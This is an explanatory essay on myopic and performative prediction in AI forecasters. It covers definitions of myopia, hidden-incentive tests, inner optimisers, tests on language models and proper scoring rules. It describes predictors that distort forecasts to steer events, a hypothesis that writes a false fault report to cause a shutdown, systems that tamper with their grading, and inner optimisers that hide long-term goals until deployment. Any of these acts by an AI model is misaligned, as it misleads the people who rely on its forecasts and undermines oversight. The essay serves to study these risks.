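A predictor is myopic if it optimizes only its loss on the current example, whether or not the examples are independent. If answers can't affect later examples, a predictor that also optimizes its future losses will give the same answers as a myopic one. We therefore can't tell whether a predictor is myopic by observing it on independent examples.

Examples can also depend heavily on each other without giving a far-sighted predictor any advantage over a myopic one. Each word in a finished book depends on the words before it. But under log loss, the loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on each word given the preceding ones, so the best predictor of each next word is also the best predictor of the passage. A far-sighted predictor could lower its total loss by distorting a prediction only if its predictions could change the text.

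A myopic predictor can still use the past. A weather forecaster can consult a century of records and aim only to be right about tomorrow. Demski gives sequential prediction as the general case, since the goal is to predict each next item accurately from whatever history is available, rather than to maximize overall accuracy. He considered the reverse, a system with foresight but no memory, more exotic. But a simple one is possible in the two-number problem in Krueger and colleagues' paper, where always guessing just over 0.5 for B can improve results in later rounds and requires no record of earlier ones.

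### Objectives over outputs

Hubinger thought that even absolute myopia was too weak to rule out deception. In a reply to Demski, he distinguished objectives over states of the world, over the system's own experience, and over its output. He expected an objective over the world to turn too easily into full agency. An objective over experience might lead a system to gather resources to simulate itself having the desired experience. He wanted the objective to depend only on the output, not on what the output causes, so that a predictor would aim only to make the best prediction it can.

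For a single forecast, the misreporting penalty D(*q*, *p*) seems to fit this description, provided the predictor works out the probability *q* first and holds it fixed while choosing the report *p*. But a commenter worried that anyone can rewrite a goal about the world as a goal about outputs by assigning each possible output the expected value of what would follow. In the two-round example, the report 0.5 gets a total loss of 1.39 and the report 0.72 gets 0.90. The resulting list contains only forecasts and their losses. A predictor that picks the forecast with the lowest listed loss reports 0.72, and it is absolutely myopic if the listed loss is its loss for the first question.

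Hubinger agreed. He had considered asking for a *simple* function of the output, but decided simplicity was the wrong test and asked instead for a function that "doesn't go through the consequences of said output". This seems to me the right fix, but it makes the definition depend on how the system arrives at its answer, so a complete record of its questions and answers wouldn't be enough to check whether the system is myopic.

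Another commenter pointed out that "output" has to mean the answer as the system's code formally defines it. If it meant the contents of certain memory cells, a system aiming for a particular output would be aiming for a particular state of the world, and would have an incentive to protect the hardware.

The rewriting also works in reverse. Let M(*s*, *a*) be a supervisor's score for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let *s*′ be the situation that follows. Define a new reward

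R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = M(*s*, *a*) − γ·max M(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. For a learner that maximises the discounted sum of R, the value of an action is exactly M(*s*, *a*), because the subtracted term cancels the value of what comes next. It therefore prefers the same actions as a learner with γ = 0 that maximises M. Whether a system is far-sighted depends on what goes into its score as well as on how many steps it counts.

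*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval. An overseer judges whether each step seems likely to turn out well, and the learner optimises that judgment one step at a time. The planning stays with the overseer, who can refuse to approve a step. This is a real safeguard, but it comes from the overseer's judgment and would disappear if the approval scores rewarded distorted forecasts.

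A similar disagreement arose over imitation. Hubinger counts a system as myopic if, at each step, it only tries to match what a far-sighted person would do. Critics replied that this makes the word nearly useless, since a system could "myopically" imitate a far-sighted machine and behave exactly like it. He answered that the two would still differ internally. If the machine had an odd habit, the imitator would copy it, but a system pursuing the machine's goal directly would not.

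*Open Problems with Myopia* observes that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. For example, a predictor whose only goal was to announce 0.72 would be myopic but would still mislead the builder and the landlord. The post considers such goals unlikely to matter in practice, but concludes that knowing a system is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

Hubinger has also described myopic thinking as having a goal that is a function of one's output across a boundary between agent and environment, but admitted this was still not very well specified. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) attempts a more formal treatment that assumes such a boundary and separates the parts of an agent's reasoning that depend on an action's consequences from those that depend on the agent's own structure.

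### The dispute over the term

One reader went to Demski's October 2019 post for a definition of myopia and complained that it left him more confused about what Demski meant. Demski replied about five months later that he had been using the word as a "focusing object", a way to direct attention to a group of related ideas. He thought any definition, including his own, was probably too hasty. He had first tried the name "partial agency" so that people wouldn't assume he meant one of the better-defined notions.

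The complaint was fair, because people were using the word for different properties. In a later discussion, Hubinger agreed that it was badly overloaded and listed three conflicting definitions of myopic *training*:

- the learner's discount factor is 0
- the discount factor is 0, and training also discourages the system from cooperating with its past self
- no human looks at the model's output when evaluating it

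A system could meet the first and fail the third, for example when a supervisor scores each action separately. None of the three describes how the trained system thinks, which is what Hubinger cared about most. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "myopia" to mean myopic cognition rather than myopic training, but says it is not yet clear exactly what myopic cognition is.

The LessWrong reference page describes a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises solely for the current query or task, without attempting to influence future outcomes. This is close to Hubinger's original wording, and it leaves open whether the agent may influence the outcome of the current query. In 2025 Demski still called myopia a cluster of things that people were trying to form into a research programme.

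## Whether ordinary training produces myopic predictors

Demski's definitions describe what a myopic system would do, but not whether any training method produces one. In 2019 he guessed that supervised learning, which corrects a predictor towards known answers one example at a time, encourages something close to myopia by default. His argument is about which parameters training strengthens when one answer has made a later question easier.

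### Which parameters get the credit

In *Partial Agency*, Demski imagines a network that accepts a slightly worse loss on one question to make a later question much easier. The training program handles the two questions separately. On the first, it shifts the parameters towards a better answer to that question, and so away from accepting the worse loss. On the second, it strengthens the parameters that produced the good answer, which need not be the ones that made the question easy.

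To work through the stadium vote and the café in numbers, suppose one parameter sets the network's score for the vote and another sets its score for the café. The network converts each score into a probability, so that a score of 0 means 50%, 0.94 means 72% and 3.89 means 98%. Under log loss, gradient descent changes a score by a small step size times the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. The vote parameter starts at 0.94, so its average correction is initially the step size times (0.5 − 0.72), or −0.22 times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, about 100 repetitions bring the announced probability down to 52%.

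The café's closure doesn't affect this process. The program calculates how the café loss depends on each parameter while holding the outcome fixed, and the vote parameter isn't used in the café forecast. This has the same effect as a stop-gradient, although nobody added one, because the program can't differentiate through the landlord's decision.

By chance, however, the parameters that distort the first answer may also help to exploit the second. Suppose the only available parameter, perhaps representing "this district is about to change", sets the score for the vote and also feeds into the score for the café. While the landlord keeps reacting, the café closes 98% of the time. If the parameter starts at 0.94, which gives a prediction of 72% for both questions, the vote pulls it down by 0.22 and the café pulls it up by 0.98 − 0.72 = 0.26. Because the upward pull is larger, training strengthens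 the distortion until the network settles on about 74% for both questions.

Suppose the predictor also has a spare parameter that affects only the café forecast. It receives the same upward pull of 0.26 as the shared parameter but none of the downward pull, so it grows quickly. As it grows, the café forecast's error shrinks, which weakens the upward pull on the shared parameter. After about eight repetitions, the café forecast has reached 76%, and the downward pull on the shared parameter from the vote exceeds the upward pull from the café. From then on, the shared parameter falls, and the spare parameter replaces its contribution to the café forecast.

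Demski compares such spare patterns to parasites, which benefit from the manipulation without helping to sustain it. Once parasites share the reward, a manipulative pattern may not receive enough to persist. The argument assumes that such parasites are available, which seems likely in a large network with many ways to produce the same answer. It hasn't been proved, and Demski asked whether anyone could formalise it.

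The argument doesn't depend on gradient descent either. Solomonoff induction keeps a weight for every hypothesis and raises the weights of those that predicted well, regardless of how much weight each had when it made the prediction. Suppose the dominant hypothesis is a manipulator that predicts 72% for the vote, and a rival with a thousandth of its weight predicts 50%. Both predict that the café will close. The rival's expected loss is lower by about 0.11 each time, so it would catch up after roughly 64 repetitions. Well before the manipulator's weight becomes negligible, it can no longer move the published forecast enough to make the landlord sell.

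Hubinger objected that a far-sighted system might be simpler than a myopic one, and many learning methods favour simple systems. Demski agreed that this might make manipulators common early in training, but replied that his argument was about what training produces in the limit. The early period could matter a great deal if people use the predictor while it is still learning.

### Reinforcement learning

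A reinforcement learner treats its outputs as actions and strengthens them according to the reward that follows. REINFORCE, one of the simplest such algorithms, credits each action with all the reward received from then until the end of the episode (one self-contained run of the task).

If the vote and the café belong to one episode, and the predictor sometimes announces 50% and sometimes 72%, REINFORCE will make 72% more frequent because it leads to a lower average total loss (0.90, against 1.39 for 50%). This happens even though the algorithm has no model of the landlord. Free riders can't divert the credit, because REINFORCE assigns it to the announcement itself. If the vote ended one episode and the café began the next, the algorithm would not account for the connection between them.

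Demski later attributed the difference to what each kind of learner observes. A predictor sees what happened and can adjust its forecast towards it, but a learner that acts sees only the result of the action it took, so it must assume something about which rewards belong to which actions. Episodes are one such assumption, and he conjectured that every workable assumption leads to some form of myopia. A commenter suggested a version of REINFORCE without episodes, in which each reward strengthens all earlier actions, with less effect on those taken longer ago. Demski conceded that this looked like a plausible counterexample.

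### The evolutionary claim

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate models, discard the ones that score badly, and copy the others with small random changes. A commenter on *Partial Agency* argued that, given enough time, such methods would tend to produce non-myopic models. A parameter value that lowered loss in later rounds would be more likely to survive to the end than one that lowered loss now but greatly raised it later.

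In the discussion of Demski's definitions, the same commenter gave an example in which the first-round labels are random, so no model can beat chance in that round. Models with a large value of one parameter, however, make first-round predictions that make the second round easier. The parameter doesn't affect the second-round predictions, so gradient descent has no tendency to raise it. The commenter expected evolution to raise it, because models with the large value would do better in the second round.

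Demski asked why those models in particular would do better, since an easier second round would help the whole population equally, including models without the large value. The commenter agreed that the example was wrong, and on 9 November 2019 marked the original claim as apparently incorrect. The commenter had mistakenly applied an argument about one theoretical training algorithm to evolutionary algorithms in general.

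The reply works only if the candidates share a world. Suppose ten forecasters are in the same city, and one announces 72%, which prompts the landlord to sell. This manipulator's total loss is 0.90. The other nine report honestly on the vote and also foresee the closure, so they each lose only 0.79, and selection removes the manipulator. But if each forecaster is in a different city, the manipulator still loses 0.90 while the others each lose 1.39, because nobody has made their cafés easier to predict, so selection keeps the manipulator.

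### Tests of hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues ran experiments of this second kind, in which each learner had its own copy of the environment. They designed two very simple tasks, called unit tests, where a learner could improve its score either as intended or by changing its own future data. A learner fails the test to the extent that it improves its score by changing that data. In a complicated task, a learner might ignore an incentive merely because it wasn't capable enough to find it, so they kept the tasks simple.

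The first test is the problem with the two random numbers, A and B, in which guessing above 0.5 for B makes A easier to predict next time. In the second, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The experimenters set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent should care only about the present round. They counted defection as a pass, even though cooperation earns more, because they wanted to know whether the supposedly myopic agent would respond to an incentive it was meant to ignore.

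Ordinary gradient descent passed the first test, and ordinary REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 passed the second. The experimenters then added *population-based training*, the outer procedure from their simulated news service. At fixed intervals of training steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies from the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but learners now often failed both tests.

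| Training method | Failures | With learners swapped between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent or myopic REINFORCE alone | Almost none | Almost none |
| The same, with population-based training | Often, especially with large populations and short intervals | Close to none, apart from some small populations |
| Myopic REINFORCE, with a second REINFORCE adjusting it over longer intervals | Only when the interval exceeds one step | Greatly reduced |
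| Myopic Q-learning alone | 10 of 30 runs | None |

Larger populations fail more often, probably because they are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner that the procedure can copy. Shorter intervals give the procedure more chances to copy it.

Longer time horizons explain only part of this, since population-based training produced failures even when it compared the learners after every step. The paper suggests that a correlation also contributes, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so is probably benefiting from its own earlier cooperation.

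An example in the paper's appendix shows how this preserves cooperation. Five agents are cooperating, and one switches to defection. It scores 0.5 while the others score 0, so the procedure replaces a second agent with a copy of it. In the next round the copy scores 0.5, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector scores −0.5, because it had defected the round before. The procedure then replaces the original defector with a copy of the new one, and the cycle repeats, so defection never spreads to the other three agents.

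Q-learning failed without any outer procedure. It estimates the reward from each action by averaging over its own experience, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward should affect these estimates. But the first defection after a run of cooperation earns 0.5 and each further consecutive defection earns −0.5, so the average for defection soon falls back to the average for cooperation. In the failing runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07 and the agent cooperated most of the time. This behaviour persisted in longer experiments of 50,000 steps.

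To produce these failures, the experimenters gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad defection and fixed its first state as cooperation. Without an initialisation of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that setting a discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but because the setup was contrived, it is only weak evidence that the problem arises often.

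The remedy in the table's last column is *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates has left by the time the benefit arrives, and the next learner collects it. In effect, this restores the free riders. Cooperating now raises a competitor's score, and population-based training judges learners relative to each other, so cooperation no longer gives a learner an advantage. However, with ten learners and comparisons after every step, cooperation still occurred as much as 20% of the time.

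Swapping failed in the simulated news service. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience shifted under population-based training, and it mainly made learning harder for recommenders trained without that procedure. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this environment because its copies diverge, so a recommender adapted to one audience is moved to another whose tastes call for different predictions. Real markets would probably diverge in the same way.

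The distinction between shared and separate worlds also applies to ordinary product testing. A company that tries ten versions of a forecaster on one pool of customers is comparing them in a shared world, where manipulating customers gives a version less of an advantage because the other versions benefit too. If the company gives each version its own region and keeps the one with the best record after a year, the process is much closer to population-based training, even if every version learned by plain gradient descent.

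### When only one hypothesis foresees the event

Free riding protects only against manipulation that makes events easier for everyone to predict. Demski later described a case where the same kind of competition selects for a hypothesis that makes the world harder to predict.

He considered a Bayesian predictor, which combines the forecasts of many hypotheses according to their weights. After each event, Bayes' rule updates the weights:

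new weight = old weight × (probability the hypothesis gave to what happened) ÷ (probability the whole mixture gave to it).

Suppose each hypothesis can also write to a diagnostic log that engineers read. If one hypothesis wrote a message that made events more predictable, every hypothesis's forecasts would improve, so the one that wrote it would gain no weight. But if the message caused an event that no other hypothesis had predicted, the hypothesis that wrote it would look uniquely accurate.

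For example, take ten hypotheses with a weight of 10% each and an event that would normally happen 2% of the time, such as engineers shutting down a data feed on a given day. One hypothesis writes a false fault report that makes the shutdown 90% likely, and it forecasts 90%. The other nine know nothing about the report and forecast 2%. The mixture's probability is then

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108.

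If the shutdown happens, the manipulator's weight rises to 0.09 ÷ 0.108, or about 83%. If it doesn't happen, the weight falls to about 1%. Without the false report, the mixture would have forecast a 2% chance of shutdown, with an expected log loss of about 0.10. With the report, its expected log loss is about 2.0. The manipulator therefore very probably gains most of the weight by making the predictor's expected loss on this question twenty times higher. If all ten hypotheses had given the shutdown the same high probability, none of the weights would have changed.

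Demski compared this to evolution, which favours genes that do well relative to other genes even when the whole species suffers. He imagined a gene that makes the air harder for everyone to breathe, but affects its carriers slightly less. Such a gene could spread until the population died out. He calls the analogous behaviour in a predictor "evolving to extinction", although he admits that nothing in the Bayesian model corresponds to extinction.

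In the example, most of the accuracy loss occurs while the manipulator is gaining weight. If it repeats the manipulation after its weight reaches 83%, the mixture gives the second shutdown a probability of about 75%, and the loss when the shutdown happens is only 0.28. Accuracy would suffer for longer if several manipulators with different schemes had similar weights, because each would cause events to which the others had given low probability.

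The mechanism needs hypotheses that can do more than supply a number. One of Demski's readers pointed out that a hypothesis in textbook probability theory can't write a fault report. Demski replied that in a practical system each hypothesis might be a piece of code with various effects. He also thought the mechanism doesn't need a log, because hypotheses could compete through the decisions that people base on the forecasts.

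The comparison with neural networks is looser, because gradient descent adjusts one network instead of reweighting a fixed set of competing predictors. But some researchers think that a large network acts like a collection of smaller ones, and that training mostly selects the best of them. If so, a part of the network could gain by causing events that the other parts fail to predict. Hubinger wondered whether a part could do this by accident. Demski doubted that random messages would help the part that wrote them. They settled on a narrow case where the messages could help, in which the network had to predict the log itself and the part that generated the random text could foresee that text.

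### Inner optimisers

Demski's argument shows which parameters training strengthens, but a trained network may have aims that training never rewarded directly. An *inner optimiser* is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal may differ from the training objective.

Such a system could avoid the free-rider problem. In *Partial Agency*, Demski notes that the same structure would both plan the sacrifice on the first question and exploit the result on the second. Other parts of the network couldn't easily exploit the plan because they would lack enough information about it. This resembles the earlier network with a shared parameter and no spare one, where training strengthened the distortion.

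But an inner optimiser need not be far-sighted, since it could have strange goals that concern only the present answer. It could also have long-term goals but give exactly the answers that training rewards, and not act on those goals until later. Demski therefore presents his argument as one about incentives in training, not as a case against inner optimisers.

The last possibility is the most troublesome because it doesn't require any opportunity to manipulate the data during training. A network trained only on an archive couldn't have changed any of its examples, but it might still have goals that its forecasts could serve once people began to act on them.

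One objection is that gradient descent improves systems gradually, so a network on its way to becoming a capable planner would presumably first plan badly. It would sometimes mistake training for real use and distort a forecast for no benefit. This would increase its loss, and training would then weaken the planning. A network that never tried to influence anything would avoid these mistakes. However, a weak planner may not know how to influence anything, and so may forecast honestly until it can tell training from real use. In that case, training has nothing to correct. The outcome depends on which ability develops first, and the free-rider argument doesn't establish which.

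One commenter described how a system's goal might change even if it started as the intended one. Suppose a system aims to give accurate answers, and later learns that the computer's memory stores the answers used to grade it. The accurate answers and the stored answers are always the same, so the system might gradually come to aim at matching the stored answers instead. It would then have a motive to tamper with its grading, as in Wei Dai's example of a system that overwrites its recorded loss.

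### Language models trained on existing text

A language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in text that people have already written. As in the earlier example of the finished book, predictions can't change the text, so distorting one to steer towards text that is easier to predict gains nothing.

*Steering behaviour: testing for non-myopia in language models* (2022), by Evan R. Murphy and a co-author, describes a hypothetical training text in which the word "this" appears 10,000 times. Ordinary English follows it 9,999 times. The other time, an odd symbol follows it, and then a long run of the letter *a*. Once the symbol appears, the model can predict the run almost perfectly, so a model that steered toward predictable text would give the symbol more than its true probability of 0.01%.

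Exaggerating the probability would not help the model in training. If the model raised it to 10%, its expected log loss after "this" would increase by about 0.1, and the long run of *a*s would still appear only once in the archive. The exaggeration could produce more *a*s only when the model was generating text, and nobody scores that text in pretraining.

People still disagree about whether to call such a model myopic. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates several senses of the word. The model's computation isn't short-sighted, because it has to account for what may come later in the text. Training doesn't optimise each token's prediction in isolation either. A transformer, the standard design for language models, reuses its internal calculations from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so training can devote some of the calculation at one token to later tokens, perhaps making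 the current prediction slightly worse. But pretraining is "consequence-blind", because the training text doesn't depend on what the model predicts.

The choice between "a" and "an" illustrates the first point. A commenter on Murphy's post gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a description of an orange predator from India that ended with "The animal in the cage is". The model preferred "a", which fits "tiger". When the description fitted an orangutan instead, the model split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an". The commenter took this as evidence against myopia. Murphy replied that the model was using the later word only to predict the article better, not making a worse prediction of the article so that the animal would be easier to predict. Murphy's distinction is the relevant one for the worry about manipulation.

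Consequence-blindness weakens when developers train on text that earlier models wrote, because the archive then depends partly on past outputs, which is influence in the sense used earlier. Plain gradient descent still wouldn't reward an old output for making the new archive easier to predict, but a developer who repeatedly kept the model family with the lowest loss might select for outputs that have this effect.

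### Steering after further training

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, often on complete answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes the tokens that led to a good score more likely. Both conditions missing in pretraining are now present, because the model's early tokens help determine the later ones and receive credit for that effect.

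Murphy and a co-author looked for signs of this in OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They gave each model two statements, labelled A and B, and told it to choose between them with equal probability. In the test prompts, one statement was harmless and the other was offensive or false. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the two labels. A label is neutral in itself, so they reasoned that a model that avoided the offensive statement's label might be looking ahead to the words it would have to write next.

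The experimenters ran more than 1,000 prompts, built from about 32 pairs of statements and 25 templates. Three of the four InstructGPT models gave the offensive option noticeably less probability than the alternative. The original GPT-3 models did not. When choosing between two similar statements, the InstructGPT models gave the labels nearly equal probabilities. The experimenters caution that the error bars are somewhat too narrow because many prompts shared statements or templates.

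They also realised that a myopic model could behave this way. Training might have taught it to avoid tokens that appear close to offensive text, and the label "A" is right next to the offensive statement. They planned a second experiment to distinguish the two explanations. It would compare prompts where the label alone is enough of an answer with prompts that lead the model to repeat the whole statement. A model that looks ahead should avoid the label more strongly in the second case.

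The experiment provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. According to a correction in the post, OpenAI had trained most of these InstructGPT models by supervised learning on human demonstrations and highly rated samples. The models also date from 2022, and developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training.

A model might avoid offensive text because its prompt describes an inoffensive assistant, because developers trained it to imitate a model with such a prompt, or because reinforcement learning penalised offence at the end of each conversation. One commenter noted that its behaviour could be the same in all three cases, and couldn't see why only the last should count as non-myopic. Another suggested that reinforcement learning mostly uses predictions about later text that the pretrained model already computes. If so, reinforcement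 learning changes how the model uses its foresight more than how much foresight it has.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a follow-up from the team behind the unit tests, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. The main obstacle is giving the model its goal. A prompt could state the goal, but the result might depend on the wording. The preferred method is to fine-tune the model on the test with reinforcement learning that rewards only the present round. According to the post, failing the test after this training would be fairly strong evidence that the model was dangerous. Yet a pretrained model might cooperate only because it was imitating far-sighted people, and a capable one might recognise the test from a description in its training data. One suggestion is to run the test in an invented language, where imitation would help less.

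Whether training gives a forecaster an incentive to distort its forecasts largely depends on what the reward covers. The start-ups that train forecasters on past events create no such incentive. But if developers let a model hold a long conversation with a user and reward its average accuracy over everything the user later reports, they will reward early forecasts that lead the user to do something predictable. The model could learn to make such forecasts without a plan or an inner optimiser, as long as the same kind of forecast was rewarded in enough conversations.

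## Self-fulfilling predictions, which myopia does not rule out

Even a predictor with absolute myopia can gain by changing the event it is forecasting, because the gain comes from its current prediction. This gives it an incentive to favor predictions that make the event more certain.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour could ruin a sound bank. Depositors hear that the bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their savings. The bank has lent most of the money out and can't pay everyone, so it fails. Merton called a false rumour that makes itself true in this way a self-fulfilling prophecy. A predictor that announced the failure in advance would have scored very well on that one question.

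### When a correct public forecast exists

Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of the event once the predictor has publicly announced *p*. A forecast is a *fixed point* if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it. Every correct forecast of an eclipse is a fixed point, because the announcement doesn't affect the eclipse. A *self-fulfilling prediction* is one that comes true partly because someone made it.

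Morgenstern had feared that an authoritative economic forecast would always make itself wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in one paper, and Herbert Simon in another, answered him by showing that a correct public forecast exists as long as the public reacts continuously. This means that a small change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in the outcome. Simon wrote about election polls, which may draw voters to the leading candidate or rally them to the trailing one.

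For a single probability, we can sketch the proof by plotting *f*(*p*) against *p* in a square, along with the diagonal where the two are equal. The curve can't lie below the diagonal at *p* = 0 or above it at *p* = 1. If the curve is unbroken, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the value of *p* there is a correct forecast.

Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose drivers change their route only when the forecast probability of a traffic jam is at least 50%, so a jam is 90% likely if the forecast is below 50% and 10% likely otherwise. Then every forecast below 50% is too low, and every other forecast is too high. Even when a correct forecast exists, the theorem doesn't imply that it is the only one or that a predictor will announce it.

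### An example with one fixed point

Suppose a newspaper's predictor forecasts whether a small airline will collapse this year, and suppliers tighten their terms when the forecast is gloomy. Announcing *p* makes the collapse happen with probability

*f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

The only fixed point is 0.5. With the formula for squared error from the first section, the expected loss from announcing *p* comes to

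0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*².

The table splits this loss into the penalty for misreporting, (*p* − *f*)², and the uncertainty of the event, *f*(1 − *f*).

| Report | Probability that follows | Misreporting penalty | Uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
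| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only honest report has the worst expected score. A predictor that takes its influence into account will announce either that the airline is certain to collapse or that it is certain to survive, and it will be wrong one time in five. Both announcements have the same expected score, although the airline's employees would prefer that it predict survival.

Log loss limits the exaggeration, because the penalty for a wrong forecast of certainty is infinite. The reports that minimize expected log loss are about 0.165 and 0.835, which lead to actual probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.70. The expected log loss is 0.665, compared with 0.693 for the honest report. The predictor still misstates the probabilities by 13 percentage points.

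A second predictor only sets each report to the frequency it last observed. It announces 0.9 for many similar airlines and sees 74% of them collapse. The next year it announces 0.74 and sees 64.4% collapse, and the year after that it announces 0.644. The report's distance from 0.5 shrinks each year to three fifths of what it was, so the reports settle at 0.5. Both predictors ignore later questions, but only the second ends up reporting honestly.

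### Stable and optimal predictions

The literature on performative prediction calls the two endpoints *performatively optimal* and *performatively stable* models. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which takes into account the model's effect on its own data. A stable model is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. In the airline example, 0 and 1 are optimal and 0.5 is stable.

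Stable points may not exist in every setting, though *Performative Prediction* proves that one does if the loss is convex and continuous. Reaching it by retraining takes more. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* sets out the condition in terms of three quantities:

- γ, the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change
- β, the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change
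- ε, the sensitivity, or how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters

Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Otherwise, it may still converge, but there is no guarantee. For squared error in the airline example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the slope of *f*, so convergence is guaranteed if the slope is less than 1.

The reaction *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p* just fails the condition. A predictor that starts at 0.9 observes 10%, announces 0.1, observes 90%, and alternates forever, although 0.5 would have been correct. If it instead trains on the pooled data from the first two rounds, the average is 50% and it reaches the fixed point at once. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that methods that also train on data from earlier rounds converge for a broader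 class of problems than plain retraining, and can converge faster than is possible with plain retraining.

A stable point can have a high loss. *Performative Prediction* shows that, under fairly strong conditions on the loss, stable and optimal points all lie in a small neighbourhood of each other, so retraining seemed an easy way to get a nearly optimal model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable point has the highest possible performative risk, by an arbitrarily large margin. In its example, this happens when ε is above γ/(2β), and retraining still converges if ε is below γ/β. The two results are compatible because the neighbourhood widens as the data become more sensitive to the model. The airline's slope of 0.6 lies between the two thresholds of 0.5 and 1, so retraining reliably leads to the report with the worst score.

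For a firm that wants low loss, this is a defect in retraining, and some papers look for methods that find the optimal point instead. Anyone who wants honest probabilities should prefer the stable point, because in the airline example, minimising the performative risk would produce the forecaster that predicts collapse with certainty.

### Honest reporting under influence

The theory of scoring rules has mostly assumed this problem away. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy's explicit 1956 assumption that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* and ask when the best-scoring report is a fixed point.

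They first show that no strictly proper rule is safe. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction *f* that has this probability as its only fixed point and under which some other report scores better. If the public reacts so that the true probability always equals the forecast, every report is a fixed point. Under squared error, the expected loss is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest at 0 and 1. If the true probability instead falls slightly short of the forecast, so that only one fixed point remains, the scores barely change and an extreme report still scores better than the honest one.

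Such cases are typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if *f* comes from a reasonably smooth random distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best-scoring report. As with the landlord who responded gradually, moving the report slightly away from a fixed point brings a negligible penalty for misreporting but changes the event's uncertainty in direct proportion to the move, so a small distortion in the right direction improves the score. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as *f* being flat at exactly that point.

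Under squared error, the best report satisfies a simple equation whenever it isn't 0 or 1:

*p* − *f*(*p*) = (slope of *f* at *p*) × (*p* − 0.5).

Suppose the slope is only 0.2 and the fixed point is 0.8. The best-scoring report is 0.9, after which the event happens 82% of the time. The distortion lowers the expected loss from 0.160 to 0.154, a gain that would be hard to notice in a track record. When people react against the forecast, the slope is negative and the distortion moves the report toward 50% instead of away from it. If the chance of a traffic jam is 0.6 − 0.5*p*, the honest forecast is 40%, but announcing 42.5% scores better because it deters a few more drivers and makes it more predictable that the road will be clear.

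The size of the misreport depends on the predictor's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for squared error and two outcomes, the report can differ from the resulting probability by at most half the steepest slope of *f*. For log loss, the limit is about 0.22 times that slope. In their simulations with straight-line reactions, these bounds were exact for slopes up to 0.5. Under squared error, the errors shrank again at steeper slopes, partly because a strongly influential forecast comes close to making itself true.

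They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear reactions, of which 948 finished within the time limit. The best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the distribution that followed it, measured as straight-line distance across the five probabilities, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 0.14 away. These are toy reactions, and nobody has measured how the public responds to an AI forecaster well enough to say which slopes are realistic.

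### Better scoring rules

A different scoring rule can shrink the misreport, at least for yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, if the slope of *f* has a known limit, some proper rule keeps the error of the best report as small as one likes. Their construction uses exponentials. One rule of this type rewards a report *p* with

- e^(*kp*) × (1/*k* + 1 − *p*) if the event happens
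- e^(*kp*) × (1/*k* − *p*) if it doesn't.

The rule is strictly proper for any positive *k*, and the misreport it encourages equals the slope of *f* divided by *k*. With *k* = 60, the airline predictor does best by announcing 52.5%, and the airline then has a 51.5% chance of collapsing. This reduces the error from 20 percentage points to one.

But this rule penalizes errors very unevenly. It penalizes a small misreport about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A network trained on such a loss would learn to be very accurate in one part of the range and might learn almost nothing in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule achieving such accuracy has this flaw, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

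With three or more outcomes, even the impractical solution fails, because no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the predictor's influence is small, the lowest error bound that any such rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. This matters for general forecasting systems, because many questions people ask them have more than two possible answers.

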